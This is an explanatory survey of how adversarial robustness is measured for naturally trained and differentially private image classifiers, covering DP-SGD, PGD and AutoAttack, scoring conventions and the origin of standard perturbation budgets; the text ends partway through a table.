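# Measuring the adversarial robustness of naturally trained and differentially private neural networks

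## What is being compared, and how is robustness scored?

Differentially private training limits how much a neural network reveals about any one training example. Researchers disagree on whether it makes image classifiers easier or harder to fool. *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020) reports that private networks were more fragile than ordinary ones, while *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (Bu and Zhang, 2022) reports private networks that withstood attack better than their ordinary counterparts.

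The question is still open, and it matters when a classifier is trained on sensitive images and people have a reason to deceive it, as in medical imaging or video surveillance. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) mostly agreed with Tursynbek and colleagues in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*. So do Xu and Chen (2026), who argue from theory in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* that the noise in private training makes a network more vulnerable. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a paper on attacks that reconstruct training data, cites findings from both sides.

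The baseline in all these comparisons is natural training, which uses no privacy protection and no deliberately altered images.

### The attacker

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong. In a typical case, the network labels a photograph of a cat as a truck because of changes too faint for a person to notice.

To make robustness testable, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask researchers to state a threat model, meaning the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The usual goal in this literature is to make the network output any wrong label. The attacker's capability is limited by the size of the change, so the attacker may add to the image x any perturbation p whose norm is at most γ, the attack budget. The l-infinity norm of p is the largest change to any one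 pixel value, and the l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The standard assumption about knowledge is the white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the whole network, including its weights, and can compute its gradients. A network that resists this attacker also resists one who knows less, but a network that resists a less informed attacker may still fail against this one.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) lists three definitions of what it means for a network to get an altered image wrong. The first requires a label different from the one the network gave the original image, the second a label that is wrong for the altered image, and the third a label different from the original's true one. These nearly coincide when the changes are tiny and the network is accurate, but they can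 differ on images that the network already misclassifies. If a network calls a cat a dog and a perturbation makes it answer "cat", the attack succeeds by the first definition even though the network is now right. Differentially private networks usually misclassify more unmodified images than naturally trained ones, so such cases are not negligible in this comparison.

### Robust accuracy, and why attacks only bound it

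Natural accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network f classifies correctly. Robust accuracy extends the idea to all permitted perturbations. For N test pairs (x, y), where y is the true label:

robust accuracy at γ = (1/N) × the number of pairs for which f(x + p) = y for every p with ‖p‖ ≤ γ

The attacker can choose p = 0, so images that the network already misclassifies lower its robustness score. The score equals natural accuracy at γ = 0 and can only stay the same or fall as γ grows.

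Robustness is hard to compute exactly because the definition covers every p. A small color image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and nobody can try all the ways of nudging them. The exact computation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020, *RobustBench*). Researchers instead run an attack, which is a search, usually guided by the network's gradients, for one p that makes the network misclassify the image. If the search finds one, the network is not robust on that image. If it finds none, perhaps no such p exists, or perhaps the search missed it. Both kinds of image count as robust in the measured score, so the score is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

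A stronger attack brings the bound down toward the truth, as Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, explain. For a comparison this has an awkward consequence. Say an attack leaves network A with 70% and network B with 60%. If something about A's gradients misleads the search, A's true figure might be 50%, and B would be the more robust of the two. Two upper bounds do not settle an order unless the attack is about equally effective on both networks. (Certificates, which are mathematical proofs that no perturbation within the budget works, give lower bounds, often far below the truth.)

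### Success rate

Many papers report an attack success rate instead. In the definition that Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, give for attacks that aim at any wrong label, the denominator is only the images that the network classified correctly to begin with:

success rate = correct images that the attack turns wrong / all correct images

The conversion is a single multiplication:

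robust accuracy = natural accuracy × (1 − success rate)

Suppose two hypothetical networks are tested on the same 1,000 images. Network A classifies 950 correctly, and an attack flips 380 of them. The attack's success rate is 40%, and the 570 surviving images give A a measured robust accuracy of 57%. Network B classifies 800 correctly, and the same attack flips 240 of them, for a success rate of 30% and a robust accuracy of 56%. B is clearly more robust by success rate, but A is slightly ahead by robust accuracy. The rankings differ because success rate is a share of the images each network originally classified correctly, while robust accuracy is a share of all 1,000.

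*RobustBlack* (2024) uses success rate because robust accuracy mixes a network's resistance to attack with its accuracy before the attack. But success rate can make an inaccurate network look robust. Attacks on a classifier that answers "cat" to every picture have a success rate of 0%, since no perturbation changes its answer, yet its robust accuracy on a balanced test with ten classes is only 10%. Someone who has to rely on the classifier presumably cares about robust accuracy. Someone studying how private training affects a network's sensitivity may want both scores, and either can be calculated from the other if natural accuracy is known.

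The early studies used different measures. Tursynbek and colleagues plotted accuracy under attack, and Bu and Zhang also report robust accuracy, whereas Boenisch and colleagues reported success rates for attacks on 1,000 randomly chosen test images that the network in question had classified correctly. These percentages cannot be compared without conversion. Definitions of success rate also differ. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) divides by all samples, which would give network A 38% instead of 40%. Under the definition of Dong and colleagues, subtracting the success rate from 100% gives robust accuracy only if natural accuracy is perfect.

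### The smallest perturbation that succeeds

The other common approach sets no fixed budget and looks for the smallest perturbation that fools the network on each image. A larger minimum means the network is more robust at that image. Here too, an attack gives only an upper bound on this minimum, because the search may have missed a smaller perturbation.

Papers then reduce the list of distances to one number in different ways. Carlini and colleagues mention the average and the median. Tursynbek and colleagues averaged an estimate of the distance from each test image to the nearest decision boundary, the surface where the network's answer changes. Boenisch and colleagues reported the perturbation needed for a 100% success rate, which depends on the images that need the largest perturbations. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used the distortion sufficient for a 90% success rate.

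Average distance and robust accuracy can rank networks differently. Suppose five images, all classified correctly, have smallest successful perturbations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.5 on one network, and of 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.6 and 0.6 on another. The first network has the larger average, 0.62 against 0.57, but at a budget of 0.5 its robust accuracy is 40% and the second network's is 100%. At a budget of 1.0, the first network has the higher robust accuracy, 20% against 0%.

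The full list of distances is more useful than any summary of it because, as Dong and colleagues note, it gives robust accuracy at every perturbation budget γ. Robust accuracy at a given γ is found by counting the correctly classified images whose smallest successful perturbation is larger than γ. Plotting it against γ gives a robustness curve. In their tests of defended networks, the ranking of two defenses could change with the budget, so a score at a single γ may reflect the choice of γ as much as the networks.

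### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a property of a procedure, which in this case is the whole training run: a dataset goes in, and a set of weights comes out, with some randomness along the way. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, a practical guide from Google, call two datasets neighbors if one is a copy of the other with a single record added or removed. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any neighbors D and D′ and any set S of possible outcomes,

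Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget, and smaller values mean more privacy. At ε = δ = 0, the data have no influence on the result, so privacy is perfect but training is useless. At ε = 2, the multiplier e^ε is about 7.4, so an outcome with a 1% chance without a certain photograph has at most about a 7.4% chance with it, plus δ. The δ is a small allowance for the bound to fail, and researchers usually keep it below one over the number of training examples. Ponomareva and colleagues put the usual range in deep learning at ε of 10 or less. The guarantee holds even if the adversary reads the weights and knows every other record in the dataset.

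### One step of DP-SGD

The standard way to obtain this guarantee is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, gave it the form now in general use for neural networks. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent takes a batch of examples, averages their gradients and moves the weights a little way downhill. DP-SGD changes what happens to the gradients before the move:

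1. Draw a random batch, including each of the N training examples with probability B/N, so that the expected batch size is B.
2. Compute a separate gradient g for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to length R, the clipping norm, by multiplying it by min(1, R/‖g‖). With R = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size and keeps its direction, and one of length 0.4 passes unchanged.
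4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σR to every coordinate of the sum. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
5. Divide by B to get a noisy average.
6. Multiply by the learning rate η and subtract the result from the weights.

Differentially private training has to clip each example's gradient separately, because clipping only the batch average would not limit how much one unusual photograph contributes. Clipping the average is usually enough for the many people who clip gradients for reasons other than privacy.

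The clipping norm R and the learning rate do not affect the privacy guarantee, although both have a large effect on training. After clipping, one example can shift the gradient sum by at most R, and the noise has scale σR. Doubling R doubles both, so the guarantee stays the same. The learning rate only rescales the result after the noise has made it private. The guarantee depends on the noise multiplier σ, the batch size B relative to the dataset size N, and the number of steps T. In the range that the theorem of Abadi and colleagues covers, ε grows roughly in proportion to (B/N) × √T / σ for a fixed δ. In their worked example, batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4, 10,000 steps and δ = 0.00001 give ε ≈ 1.26. An older accounting method gives 9.34 for the same run. A reported ε is therefore an upper bound on how much the run can leak, and it depends partly on the accounting method.

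Researchers can therefore train many networks with identical privacy budgets but quite different behavior by varying R and η, and Bu and Zhang base much of their argument on this. Ponomareva and colleagues give two caveats. First, some papers fold R into the noise scale σ, and in that notation changing R while holding σ fixed changes the privacy guarantee. Second, searching over settings using the private data also leaks some information, which a rigorous privacy statement has to include.

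Differential privacy compares what training would produce from two datasets that differ by one record, while robust accuracy is measured by changing the inputs to a single trained network. A privacy guarantee therefore doesn't guarantee robustness on test images. A classifier that always answers "cat" is perfectly private, and no perturbation can change its answer. A network with random weights that never saw any data is just as private, but a small perturbation could change its answer. Some robustness certificates apply the mathematics of differential privacy to the pixels of an image instead of the records of a training set. Bu and Zhang point out that this doesn't protect the training examples.

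### Notation and datasets

Both fields are fond of the letter ε. An ε of 8 is normally a privacy budget, and an ε of 8/255 is normally a limit on pixel changes. The main studies differ in how they keep the two apart, if they do:

| Study | Privacy budget | Attack budget | Clipping norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tursynbek and colleagues | (ℰ, δ) | ε | C |
| Boenisch and colleagues | (ε, δ) | ε | C |
| Bu and Zhang | (ε, δ) | γ | R |
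| Xu and Chen | (ε, α) | ζ̄ | C |

Most of the evidence comes from four public image datasets. Researchers treat the training images as if they were secret.

- MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, in grayscale, at 28 by 28 pixels.
- Fashion-MNIST copies that format with ten kinds of clothing and accessories, and is harder to classify.
- CIFAR-10 consists of color photographs at 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks.
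- CelebA holds more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces at 178 by 218 pixels, and Bu and Zhang trained networks to tell whether the person is smiling.

An MNIST digit consists of 784 numbers and a full-size CelebA face of 116,412. This difference alone could change the robustness scores. When Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained separate networks on the same pictures at several resolutions, adversarial examples became easier to construct as the resolution rose.

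## How do projected gradient attacks work, and when are they too weak?

Training changes a network's weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. A gradient attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise the loss. The loss is usually cross-entropy, −log q, where q is the probability the network gives the true label. The standard gradient attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite the "descent" in its name, it repeatedly takes a small step that increases the loss, then projects the perturbation back into the budget if it has left.

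Let p be the perturbation so far, α the step size, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels (in DP-SGD, g was the gradient with respect to the weights). Pixel values run from 0 to 1. One l-infinity step is:

1. Replace p by p + α × sign(g).
2. Clip every coordinate of p to the range from −γ to γ.
3. Clip every pixel of x + p to the range from 0 to 1.

One l2 step is:

1. Replace p by p + α × g/‖g‖₂.
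2. If ‖p‖₂ is larger than γ, multiply p by γ/‖p‖₂.
3. Clip every pixel of x + p to the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose the gradient on three pixels is (0.3, −0.001, 0). The l-infinity step moves the first pixel up by α and the second down by α, even though the second barely affects the loss, and doesn't change the third. The l2 step changes almost only the first pixel. Each step follows the direction of steepest ascent under its own norm. The final clipping can't push the perturbation over the budget, because the original pixel values are valid and clipping only moves a pixel closer to its original value.

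### Steps, starts and restarts

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single l-infinity step from the unmodified image, with α = γ. It needs only one gradient, but that gradient may poorly predict the loss at the edge of the ball. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes. It scored each attack by how closely its robustness curve matched the curve formed from the best result of any attack on each image, with 100% meaning a perfect match. For l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, FGSM scored 62.9% and the best attack scored 97.6%.

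Taking many smaller steps lets the attack follow a curved loss. However, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) found that with a fixed step size the loss usually levels off after a few iterations, so an attack with 1,000 steps is not necessarily stronger than one with 50.

Most versions of PGD start from a random point in the ball, which helps the search escape places where the loss is flat or has a minor peak. Researchers often run the attack several times from different random starts and count an image as robust only if every run fails. Restarts use computation that could go into a longer run. Cinà and colleagues tested a strong PGD variant with an l1 limit and found that one software library's version scored about 26%, while the original code scored 90.9%. They traced the gap to the library's use of five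 random starts instead of one, which used up the allowed passes too early.

A simpler mistake is to return the last perturbation instead of the best one. The search may pass through a point that the network misclassifies and then step away from it, in which case the image counts as robust even though the attack had already succeeded. According to Cinà and colleagues, many implementations make this mistake.

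### A linear classifier, where the exact answer is known

Robust accuracy is hard to compute exactly for most networks, but easy for a linear classifier. For each class j, such a classifier computes a score, called a logit, z_j = w_j · x + b_j, and it answers with the class whose logit is largest. The margin of the true class y against a rival class j is

m_j = z_y − z_j = v_j · x + b_y − b_j, where v_j = w_y − w_j

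A perturbation p changes this margin by v_j · p. The attacker wants to make that as negative as possible:

- With ‖p‖∞ ≤ γ, the margin can fall by at most γ‖v_j‖₁, and p = −γ × sign(v_j) achieves this.
- With ‖p‖₂ ≤ γ, it can fall by at most γ‖v_j‖₂, and p = −γ × v_j/‖v_j‖₂ achieves this.

The l1 norm, ‖v_j‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of v_j's coordinates. It appears in the l-infinity case because the attacker can change every pixel by the full γ, each in the most harmful direction, and the effects add up. In the l2 case, the limit applies to the length of the whole perturbation, so the best attack moves the input directly opposite to v_j.

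The classifier is therefore robust on an image exactly when m_j is larger than γ‖v_j‖₁ (or γ‖v_j‖₂) for every rival class. The smallest perturbation that brings the image to a decision boundary is the smallest value of m_j/‖v_j‖₁ (or m_j/‖v_j‖₂) over the rivals, and this gives the whole robustness curve without any search. Take an image of two pixels with one rival class, v = (3, −4) and a margin of 0.1. The l1 norm of v is 7 and its l2 norm is 5, so the boundary is 0.0143 away in l-infinity distance and 0.02 away in l2 distance. An l-infinity budget of 4/255, or 0.0157, is enough to fool this classifier. (The formulas ignore the limits on pixel values. For l-infinity, the correction is to move each pixel by γ or as far as its valid range allows, whichever is less.)

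How close does a gradient attack come? The gradient of the cross-entropy loss for a linear classifier is

g = −Σ q_j v_j, summed over the rival classes

where q_j is the probability of class j. With only one rival, g points along −v, so FGSM finds the worst perturbation in one step. The same is true of one l2 step of length γ. With several rivals, g is a blend of directions weighted by the classes' probabilities, and a single step may be a compromise that is not the best against any of them. Attacking each rival class separately, by raising z_j − z_y, removes the compromise and makes one step exact again.

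Bu and Zhang use a closed form like this in their theoretical analysis. Their classifier has two classes and gives all d coordinates a weight of 1, so with a budget of γ, an l-infinity attack lowers the score by dγ and an l2 attack lowers it by √d × γ. An l2 budget of γ thus lowers the score as much as an l-infinity budget of γ/√d.

The formula doesn't apply to a network in which only the last layer is linear. It would be exact if the attacker could change that layer's inputs directly, but this attacker changes pixels, which pass through nonlinear layers first. The formula is still useful for checking attack code. If an attack on a linear classifier gives a higher robust accuracy than the formula, something is wrong with the code or its settings. Such checks are worthwhile, since Cinà and colleagues found five programming errors in the attack code they tested.

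### What a bad step size does

Suppose the budget is γ = 4/255 ≈ 0.0157 in the l-infinity norm and the step size α is 0.1, the value used in one study of private networks. Each step moves every coordinate of p that has a nonzero gradient outside the range from −γ to γ, and clipping then sets it to −γ or γ. If all the gradients are nonzero, the attack only evaluates corners of the ball and never the points between them. This happens whenever α is at least 2γ, which here is about 0.0314.

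For a linear classifier with one rival class, a step this large does no harm, because the worst perturbation is a corner and the first step lands on it. On a curved loss, it can make the attack much weaker. Suppose the loss along one coordinate peaks at 0.005. At γ the gradient is negative, so the attack jumps to −γ, where the gradient is positive and the attack jumps back. It alternates for as long as it runs, while a step of 0.002 would bring it close to the peak. When PGD with such a large step starts from the unmodified image, its first step gives the same result as FGSM. The later steps try a few more corners, and code that returns only the last one may do worse than FGSM.

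The same step of 0.1 is ordinary in an l2 attack with a budget of 0.5, where it is a fifth of the radius, so a step size is hard to judge without knowing the budget and the norm.

Croce and Hein tested three step sizes, γ/10, γ/4 and 2γ, on 43 networks designed to withstand l-infinity attacks, using 100 iterations and five restarts each time. The best step size varied between networks. A step of 2γ was much worse than the smaller steps on most networks, but it was the best of the three on a few. Croce and Hein think the gradients of those few networks were of little use to an attacker, so something closer to random search did better. Using the same step size on two networks can therefore distort a comparison between them, because it may suit only one.

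Their remedy, Auto-PGD (APGD), sets its own step size, so the user chooses only the number of iterations. The step size starts at 2γ and is reviewed at fixed checkpoints, which in a 100-iteration run are iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size was left unchanged at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it resumes from the best point found so far. The large early steps explore the ball, and the smaller later ones refine the best perturbation. APGD also adds momentum, which carries part of the previous move into the next one.

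APGD beat the best of six fixed-step PGD versions (three step sizes, with and without momentum) on 32 of the 43 networks when both used cross-entropy. The average gain was modest, with robust accuracy averaging 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the most successful PGD version. Changing the loss made a larger difference, as the same PGD version lowered the average to 50.42% with a margin-based loss.

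### Why cross-entropy can fail

For any network, the cross-entropy gradient is a sum over the rival classes, with each class's contribution multiplied by its probability q_j. When a network is very confident in the true class, all of these probabilities are tiny and so is the gradient. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a tiny gradient still works unless it is rounded to zero. If the true class's logit exceeds every rival's by 110, each rival's probability is at most about 10⁻⁴⁸, which standard single-precision arithmetic stores as zero. The gradient and its sign are then exactly zero, so PGD's steps don't change the input.

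Multiplying all of a network's logits by a large constant can produce this failure. The largest logit stays the largest, so the network's answers and true robustness don't change. Croce and Hein instead shrank the logits of a published CIFAR-10 network on which nearly all coordinates of the gradient were zero. They divided the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000, and attacked each version with 100 steps of PGD. The original version looked robust only because the zero gradients kept PGD from making progress, and shrinking the logits gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness. This is a case of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are useless to the attacker although adversarial examples exist nearby.

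One way around this is to use the margin itself as the loss:

margin loss = (largest logit of any other class) − z_y

It is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the image, and it has no probabilities that could round to zero. Many papers call it the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner. Its value still grows with the scale of the logits, so Croce and Hein propose dividing the scale out. Their difference of logits ratio, or DLR, loss is

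DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

If an image's true class has a logit of 12 and the other two classes have logits of 9 and 2, the margin loss is −3, the DLR loss is −3/10 = −0.3, and the true class has a probability of about 95%. Multiplying the logits by 100 changes the margin loss to −300 but leaves the DLR loss at −0.3. It also brings the probability of the true class so close to 1 that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes.

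In tests on networks trained to resist l-infinity attacks, the margin loss left robust accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower. The choice of loss made little difference on networks trained to resist l2 attacks. DLR's formula needs at least three classes, and the version that aims at a particular wrong class needs at least four, so neither is defined for a two-class task such as telling whether a CelebA face is smiling.

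Differentially private training changes the gradients used to update the weights, so a private network and a naturally trained one may have logits of different sizes. If one has much larger logits, a cross-entropy attack may make it look more robust even if the networks differ only in logit scale. A study that uses only cross-entropy should at least report the size of the logits or repeat the attack with a loss that doesn't depend on it.

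### AutoAttack

No single attack is reliable on every network, so Croce and Hein combined four of them into AutoAttack:

1. APGD on the cross-entropy loss, with 100 iterations.
2. Targeted APGD on the DLR loss, with 100 iterations for each of nine target classes.
3. Targeted FAB, also with nine target classes. FAB (fast adaptive boundary attack) looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses a decision boundary instead of raising the loss within a fixed ball.
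4. Square Attack, with up to 5,000 queries. It changes the image at random and keeps the changes that help, using only the network's output scores and no gradients.

Each attack runs on the images that survived the previous attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. On CIFAR-10, the nine targets are all the incorrect classes. The settings are the same for every network, so researchers can't weaken the test by choosing poor settings.

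The attacks that make up AutoAttack can give very different results. Croce and Hein measured the robust accuracy of five CIFAR-10 networks under each attack, shown in the table in percent. The l-infinity budget was 8/255, or a nearly identical 0.031 for the networks of Atzmon and Xiao.

| Network | Natural accuracy | APGD, cross-entropy | Targeted APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
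| Madry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Chan and colleagues | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

On the first network, the three gradient attacks give results within half a point of each other. Measured with cross-entropy alone, Pang and colleagues' network would look twice as robust as Madry and colleagues', but it has no robustness at this budget. A better step size doesn't help, since APGD already adjusts its own. On Xiao and colleagues' network, whose output jumps abruptly, FAB fails completely and random search does better than any of the gradient attacks.

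### How far published scores fell

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components, taken from recent papers on defenses. They measured lower robust accuracy than the published figure for all but one network. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The largest drop was on MNIST, from a published 64.25% to zero. For the one exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published score, which came from PGD with 200 iterations and 180 restarts, so ordinary PGD can be a strong attack with enough iterations and restarts.

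These results from 2020 show which parts of the attack mattered. Targeted APGD on DLR alone beat the published evaluation in 45 of the 49 cases, while APGD on cross-entropy did so in only 21. Square Attack did so in 17, including all nine on MNIST, where it was usually the strongest of the four attacks. Much of the early evidence about private networks comes from MNIST, so a gradient attack alone may be a weak test there. The networks in the 2020 results were mostly built to be robust, so the results don't show how wrong the early studies of private networks were.

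### RobustBench and its rules

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Its organizers, Croce and colleagues, accept only networks that meet three conditions:

- The gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero.
- The network is deterministic, so the same image always gets the same answer.
- The network doesn't run an optimization procedure in order to classify an image.

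Defenses that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder to run without making adversarial examples much rarer, and no standard attack works reliably on all of them. A network trained with DP-SGD normally satisfies the rules, because DP-SGD adds noise only during training.

Meeting the rules doesn't guarantee a correct score. The network of Xiao and colleagues in the table has a published robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack lowered to 18.50%. Accuracy fell to 7.40% when Croce and colleagues gave Square Attack 30 random starts instead of one. An attack without gradients had beaten the gradient-based ones by more than 10 points, which was a warning sign, and AutoAttack now flags evaluations that may be unreliable. RobustBench also accepts adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defense, and aims to show the best known estimate of each network's robust accuracy.

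### Newer attacks and current scores

AutoAttack is still the usual choice. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as RobustBench's current standard tool, and *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) credits AutoAttack, RobustBench and AttackBench with making robustness evaluations more reliable. New attacks keep appearing, including the white-box method in *SDM* (2026).

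In AttackBench, the two versions of APGD ranked first and second for l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, scoring 97.6% and 97.5%. For l2 attacks, APGD tied for first at 92.9% with DDN, which searches for the smallest perturbation. No first-place attack used a fixed step size. The code mattered about as much as the algorithm. For l-infinity attacks on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, one library's APGD scored 97% and the original code scored 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the library used DLR by default, while the original code used cross-entropy.

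AutoAttack is slow, and much of the recent work tries to match its results in less time. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) proposes the probability margin attack, whose loss is the probability of the strongest wrong class minus that of the true class. On 29 leading RobustBench networks, it came close to AutoAttack's results in about 3% of the running time. Combined with targeted APGD, it gave slightly lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on every network, in a quarter of the time. Adding more attacks, up to 17 in total, brought the robust accuracy of the top ten CIFAR-10 networks to between 0.07 and 0.99 points below AutoAttack's. For networks of this kind, AutoAttack's estimate is probably close to the true robust accuracy, or at least to the lowest that known methods can find.

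It is less clear whether the new attack would do as well on naturally trained or private networks. All 29 networks had gone through adversarial training, which uses images altered by an attack, and Croce and colleagues found that such robust networks tend to be underconfident. Like the cross-entropy gradient, the gradient of the probability margin vanishes when the network gives the true class a probability near 1. The attack could therefore fail on a network with very large logits.

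The same experiments show how a weak attack can change a ranking. For nine of the ten CIFAR-10 networks, robust accuracy was 2 to 3 points higher under 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy than under AutoAttack. For the tenth, which mixes the outputs of two networks, the gap was 6.9 points. This network ranked first under PGD with 74.96%, ahead of one with 73.98%. Under AutoAttack the order reversed, with the mixed network at 68.06% and the other at 71.10%. A lead of a few points under plain PGD is therefore weak evidence that one network is more robust than another. Bu and Zhang used plain PGD with 20 steps.

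Reduced versions of AutoAttack can be adequate if readers know what was left out. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops FAB and uses a quarter of the test images to save computation, and its scores are about half a point higher than RobustBench's.

The paper lists a network by Bartoldson and colleagues as first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard. According to the table Croce and colleagues maintain, its natural accuracy is 93.68% and its robust accuracy is 73.71% at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Wu, Song and colleagues reported a higher robust accuracy in 2025, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Their largest network had a natural accuracy of 95.76% and a robust accuracy of 74.97% under AutoAttack at the same budget. Its robust accuracy was 86.06% at an l2 budget of 0.5. The best CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's 2020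 tests had a robust accuracy of 59.53% at 8/255.

All of these leaders got their scores through adversarial training, so those scores are not a baseline for naturally or privately trained networks. Bu and Zhang cite a naturally trained ImageNet network whose accuracy falls from 76.13% to 0.00% under an attack budget of 4/255, half the budget that the CIFAR-10 leaderboard uses.

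## Where do budgets such as 4/255 and 0.5 come from?

Most digital images store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide these numbers by 255 to get values from 0 to 1, so one level becomes 1/255, or about 0.0039. An l-infinity budget of 4/255 therefore lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most four levels, about 1.6% of the full range. Some papers keep the original scale and write the budget as 4 or 8.

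An l2 budget of 0.5 normally refers to the 0-to-1 scale too, but it limits the length of the whole perturbation. An attacker could change a single value by half its range or make much smaller changes to many values across the image.

### Who chose the numbers

The best-known l-infinity budgets come from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), who used PGD both to attack networks and to train them. Their budget was 0.3 (76.5 levels out of 255) for MNIST and 8 levels for CIFAR-10, so the MNIST budget is nearly ten times as large. They justify such limits in general by saying that an altered image should still look like the original, but they don't derive either number from this requirement.

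Their results suggest why these budgets stayed in use. Under the strongest attacks, their adversarially trained networks kept 89.3% accuracy on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10, so both tests were difficult but not impossible. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply just past a budget of 0.3. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes an attempt to repeat the MNIST training with budgets from 0.1 to 1.0. The training failed above 0.3, where the distortion is easy to see.

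The argument for an upper limit is firmer. Mądry and colleagues point out that with a budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform gray. A classifier has to give these identical images the same answer, so its robust accuracy on a balanced ten-class test can't exceed 10%. They made this point about an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, which showed only that its attack was weak.

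MNIST allows a large budget partly because most of its pixels are close to black or white. If they were all exactly 0 or 1, rounding each pixel to the nearer of the two would undo any l-infinity perturbation smaller than 0.5. Rounding would not work for color photographs, because many of their pixels have intermediate values.

The l2 budgets have a similar history. In 2019, MadryLab, Mądry's research group at MIT, published a software library called *robustness*, together with trained networks and tables of their robust accuracy. For CIFAR-10, the group trained networks against l2 budgets of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 and tested them at those budgets and at 2.0. For ImageNet, it used l-infinity budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 and an l2 budget of 3.0. The library's documentation includes an example that trains a CIFAR-10 network with an l2 budget of 0.5, without explaining the choice. Bu and Zhang test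 at the same l2 budgets on CIFAR-10 and compare their networks with ones from this library.

RobustBench then made the customary budgets close to standard. Its leaderboards use 8/255 and an l2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), and 4/255 for ImageNet. Croce and colleagues took these budgets from the literature, reasoning that no perturbation within them should change an image's true label.

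That is a reason to keep a budget small, but it doesn't explain choosing 8/255 over 6/255 or 10/255. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, knew of no stated reasons for the usual values. Of the 22 papers on adversarial robustness they examined from three machine learning conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for only one budget. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) still follows convention, using a radius of 36/255 "as it is common in the literature".

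### Does the true label stay the same?

One way to test the usual justification is to measure how far apart the classes are. If two images of different classes are more than 2γ apart, no image lies within γ of both, so a classifier can in principle correctly classify every image within γ of either one. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest l-infinity distance between training images of different classes in four datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet's classes).

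| Dataset | Typical budget | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

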